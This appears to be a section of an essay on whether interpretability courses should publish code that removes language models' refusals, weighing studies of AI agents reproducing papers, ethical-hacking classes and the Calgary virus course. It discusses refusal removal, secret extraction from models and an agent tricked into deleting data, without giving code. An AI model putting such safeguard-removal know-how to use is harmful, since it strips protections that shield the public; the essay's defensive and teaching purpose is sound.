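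*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI agents could reproduce one main result from each of 100 machine learning papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers released with code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27% for papers released without the weights and 15% for those released without code. If these rates are taken at face value, withholding code would prevent more than 60% of the reproductions that would otherwise have succeeded.

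That is probably far too optimistic for refusal removal. Each group contained different papers, so the papers without code may have been harder in other ways. The researchers also didn't test the strongest closed models. An agent had to match a published number within a set tolerance, but someone who wants an uncensored model doesn't need to.

The amount of compute needed also matters. The agents reproduced only one result in 48 attempts on the papers with the largest computing budgets, and removing refusals takes little compute by comparison.

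Many of the agents also gave up early. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A person supervising the agent could catch some of these problems.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, tried to fix the same weakness with better record-keeping. Their system makes an agent list each claim it has to reproduce, save the evidence and pass a series of checks before it can finish. The agent worked from four papers without the original code, completed all 12 runs and matched all 158 results it had listed. However, the agent chose which results to list and what counted as a match, so its success rate isn't comparable with one based on somebody else's criteria.

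Three of the four papers date from 2016 or 2017, and the agent may well have learned from other people's implementations of the methods. This is a flaw in a test of general research ability, but it makes the study a closer parallel to abliteration, which also has plenty of public code.

Code still helps when an agent has nothing similar to draw on. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave agents the original code and data from published studies, with identifying details removed. The agents did well at reproducing the findings, even though in one test a model could name the title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of the papers. A tested notebook for an unfamiliar model could similarly help someone whose agent had never encountered the method.

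A company that runs a coding agent could make it refuse to help remove a model's safeguards. This would make withholding code more effective, but only against people who depend on that company. The strongest agent overall in Salunkhe and colleagues' tests was an open-weight model running on their own computers, where no provider could have intervened. Someone could also ask a hosted agent for general steering code and later change which behaviour it targets.

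For a well-known method on an ordinary model, leaving out the code probably delays a determined person by hours rather than weeks. Leaving it out could reduce risk more when the code gets past a new defence or works on a model such as gpt-oss-20b, where removing a single direction failed. Such code is closer to a research finding than a class exercise, and instructors should treat it that way.

### What happened when universities taught hacking

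Computer security instructors have taught attacks for decades, and some have checked what students did afterwards. Trabelsi (2011), in *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks*, describes students who practised two network attacks in an isolated laboratory. Their overall performance improved, but each time they did the exercise, their laptops sent considerably more malicious packets on the university's real network. Trabelsi (2012), in *Switch's CAM Table Poisoning Attack*, reports the same pattern with a different attack.

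Surveys suggest that much of this was students trying out what they had learned. Trabelsi and Ibrahim's 2013 case study, *Teaching ethical hacking in information security curriculum*, covered three attacks that overload a computer or network. *Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education* (Alashwali, 2014) reports that about 85% of the students in that study said they had tested an attack outside the isolated laboratory.

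This is strong evidence that teaching an attack in a closed laboratory doesn't stop students from using it elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of malice, since a student testing an attack on a friend's laptop can produce much the same traffic as a student stealing passwords. *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016) also used logs and surveys, and found a potentially high risk of inappropriate and illegal behaviour. It still recommends teaching attacks and defences together, with steps to reduce the risk. *Teaching DNS Spoofing Attack* covers a later exercise and again reports better student performance and significant ethical problems.

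The students' behaviour probably carries over to interpretability more than the harm does. An instructor who hands out working code for removing refusals should expect many students to try it on another model at home. But removing a model's refusals on a private laptop hurts nobody until someone misuses the answers or shares the model, whereas an attack on a campus network affects other people immediately. The university also can't detect the removal from network logs.

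Alashwali asked students directly about their intentions. The 39 undergraduates, all women at King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia, worked in groups to demonstrate an attack and write about possible defences. They had signed a pledge to use only isolated networks, their own websites and accounts they had permission to use, and had attended a presentation on cybercrime law.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, five of the 39 agreed that they might use their new skills against real systems in a way that caused damage or loss, and another four were neutral. If 5 in every 39 of the 10,000 notebook readers had bad intentions, that would be about 1,280 people instead of 10, and leaving out the code would stop 64 of them instead of an expected 0.5.

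That figure is almost certainly too high, because saying "I may" on a form is very different from doing it. Alashwali also didn't ask the question before the course, so nobody knows whether the project changed anyone's mind. But the result is a strong reason to doubt the assumption that one reader in a thousand means harm.

Of the 38 students who gave reasons for restraint, 92% chose religion, 82% ethics and 58% the lack of an incentive. Only 47% chose fear of the law, so a legal warning on the first page of a notebook may not achieve much by itself. The ranking could be quite different in another country.

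### The Calgary virus course

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which fourth-year undergraduates would write computer viruses. IT World Canada reported that the university expected 16 students. John Aycock, who taught the course, argued in a statement quoted in Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) that professionals who want to stop viruses need to be able to write one.

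Anti-virus companies were furious. eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy* quotes a joint statement by two industry groups that students could learn everything they needed by dissecting existing viruses. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos told Times Higher Education that with 80,000 viruses in existence, the world didn't need more breaking out of universities. The university refused to drop the course.

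The critics were proposing something like a stand-in exercise, and their argument applies at least as well to refusal removal, because students can already examine thousands of modified models and plenty of published results. Cluley's worry about escape is less relevant here, since an altered model doesn't spread by itself as a virus does.

Calgary responded by building an unusually strict laboratory. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes its legal, ethical, social, behavioural and technical safeguards. Students spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before they could enter. They had to sign an agreement written by the university's lawyers, or could switch to another course without penalty. A computer worked only when every member of a student's group had logged in, so anyone who wanted to break the rules needed an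 accomplice.

The room had no outside network connection, and students couldn't take their code home. Every program they wrote had to include a mechanism that stopped it from working outside the laboratory or after December 2003. At the end of the course, technicians wiped the drives.

Most of these precautions would be excessive for an interpretability class, and some wouldn't work. An expiry date can disable a virus, but a student who knows how to remove refusals can write new code after that date. The group login is easier to adopt. An instructor could put any exercise that weakens a safeguard on a shared machine and require two students to be present.

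Aycock and Barker acknowledged that they hadn't measured whether their non-technical safeguards worked, and wanted somebody to try. The Calgary course is therefore a detailed example of how to run a risky class, but it provides little evidence about which precautions matter.

The response was warmer when the university added a course on writing spyware and spam, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. The head of one filtering company said he would rather hire an engineer who had already learned how such things worked. Employers' approval suggests the training was useful to them, but it has no bearing on whether the earlier critics were right about the danger.

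### Lessons from biology

Aycock and Barker based their first set of laboratory rules on Canadian guidelines for handling biological hazards, reasoning that biologists and chemists had decades of experience with dangerous substances. The guidelines were useful for deciding who could enter, how to operate the laboratory and how to train people. They were less useful for dealing with copying, so the Calgary team wrote its own rules for disks, phones and wireless devices.

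The same problem limits what an interpretability course can borrow from biosafety, whose rules can keep a physical sample in a room but can't stop students from remembering a method. Biology is more helpful as a guide to choosing topics. Hobbhahn points out in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that protective equipment and better ventilation defend people against a virus without anyone having to create or even identify a dangerous one. A course can likewise begin with defences that don't require an attack, such as probes. These lessons come from podcasts and conversations with biosecurity researchers, not from data on what biology students do with what they learn.

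### Do students learn less without attacks?

Of the 37 of Alashwali's students who answered, 78% said that security attacks would be difficult to understand without carrying one out. But students who have just enjoyed a project are poor judges of how much they would have learned from a different one.

*Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (Mink, 2009), a German doctoral thesis, tested this by comparing two versions of a three-day security course at RWTH Aachen University, one built around attacks and the other around defences. The courses had room for 48 students. Mink divided the students into those with more and less prior knowledge, then randomly assigned them to one version or the other. At the end, each student had to find and fix the weaknesses in a badly configured computer.

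Students from the attack course averaged 6.11 points out of 15 and those from the defence course averaged 5.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students with little prior knowledge scored almost the same in both courses (5.41 for attack and 5.45 for defence). Among students with more prior knowledge, the attack group scored somewhat higher (6.82 against 5.96).

Mink and Greifeneder (2010), in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, describe a tendency in favour of teaching attacks. That description is fair, but the tendency isn't proof. The study had so few students that it could easily have missed a real benefit. Mink also found it hard to separate the two kinds of teaching, because both groups needed to know enough to take the same test. This would tend to make their results more alike.

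If the pattern is real, beginners lose very little when a course leaves out attacks, but advanced students lose more. This fits an interpretability course that starts with harmless exercises and saves anything riskier for supervised projects. However, the evidence is thin, and securing a computer is a different skill from understanding a model.

### When a course leaves out too much

An instructor can also remove so much material that students finish the course unable to judge a safeguard. Suppose they have built a probe that detects text about cooking and steered a model towards cheerfulness, but never discussed how refusals fail. If a company then announces that its new defence reduces harmful answers to almost zero, these students might well believe that the model is safe.

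Students reading about a defence should want to know whether the model still answers harmless questions sensibly, and whether anyone tried retraining the model or adapting an attack to the defence. A good exam question would give them a short, flattering report on an invented defence and ask what is missing. If most students can't identify the missing tests, the course has left out too much.

Students can learn to ask these questions without attacking a real model's refusals, but they need to see some safeguard fail. In one exercise that Feng and Baker-Robinson describe, students use an AI agent connected to a database and find that an ordinary-looking request can make it delete data. They then work with a version that prevents this by looking up only one kind of record and rejecting suspicious input.

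An interpretability course could do something similar with a model trained to keep a harmless secret. Students would extract the secret, then try again on a version with a defence. They would learn that a defence can stop the attack its designer had in mind and still fail against a slightly different one. Published totals could then show that the same thing happens with refusals.

Too much caution also does wider harm, because somebody has to evaluate the safeguards on powerful models, and people who have only read reassuring summaries will be bad at it. Advanced students are the most likely to do that work, and in Mink's study they seemed to gain the most from learning about attacks.

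### Reviewing the material before release

An outside reviewer can check, without building an attack, how the material would help an attacker. The reviewer should understand interpretability, have no stake in the course, and receive everything students will get, including solutions, data files and links. The reviewer compares each item with a textbook account that explains the idea of a refusal direction but contains no code, and records what the item adds, which parts of an attack it completes and which parts it leaves undone.

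For three common items, the result might look like this:

| Part of the work | Lecture with published totals | Notebook for a cheerful tone | Notebook for removing refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that changes activations | Open | Complete | Complete |
| Suitable example texts | Open | Complete for tone only | Complete |
| Settings that work | Open | Complete for one small model | Complete for the models covered |
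| A check that the change worked | Open | Complete for tone only | Complete |
| An altered model to share | Open | Open | Often complete |

The reader then estimates how hard each open part would be for a beginner with a coding agent, and checks whether a public program already does it. The skill required matters as much as whether the task is possible, so a reviewer who writes only "already possible" would overlook, as Arditi's team did, the demand for an easier method.

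The review should also consider the files together, because a lecture may omit a step that a solution sheet supplies, and a harmless notebook may link to a harmful one. The reviewer should date the review and repeat it each year, since new public tools can make an omission pointless and new models can make an existing notebook more useful to an attacker.

Calgary's experience suggests that outside reviewers are worth the trouble. Anti-virus researchers commented on the laboratory's rules, and a separate team assessed its security. Aycock and Barker originally planned to let students bring disks in but not take them out, and dropped the idea after reviewers objected. Reviewers also disliked letting students print their code. The instructors decided that students needed the printer, because printouts help people find mistakes, so they kept it and wrote clearer rules for handling the paper.

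An instructor who wants more than an expert's guess can run a small experiment on a harmless task, such as making an unfamiliar model write more formally. Two groups of ten volunteers get the textbook account, one group also gets the notebook, and both attempt the task. If eight people succeed with the notebook and six without it, the difference could easily be chance. If nine succeed with it and one without it, the notebook clearly helps with a difficult part of the task.

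A more direct test would be to ask a coding agent to remove a model's refusals, once with the notebook and once without it, but the instructor would then have the attack code that the course was meant to avoid.

Finally, the reader should list what each omission will prevent students from doing. If the list includes judging whether a safeguard works, the instructor needs to add something back before the course begins, such as published totals or the secret-keeping exercise.
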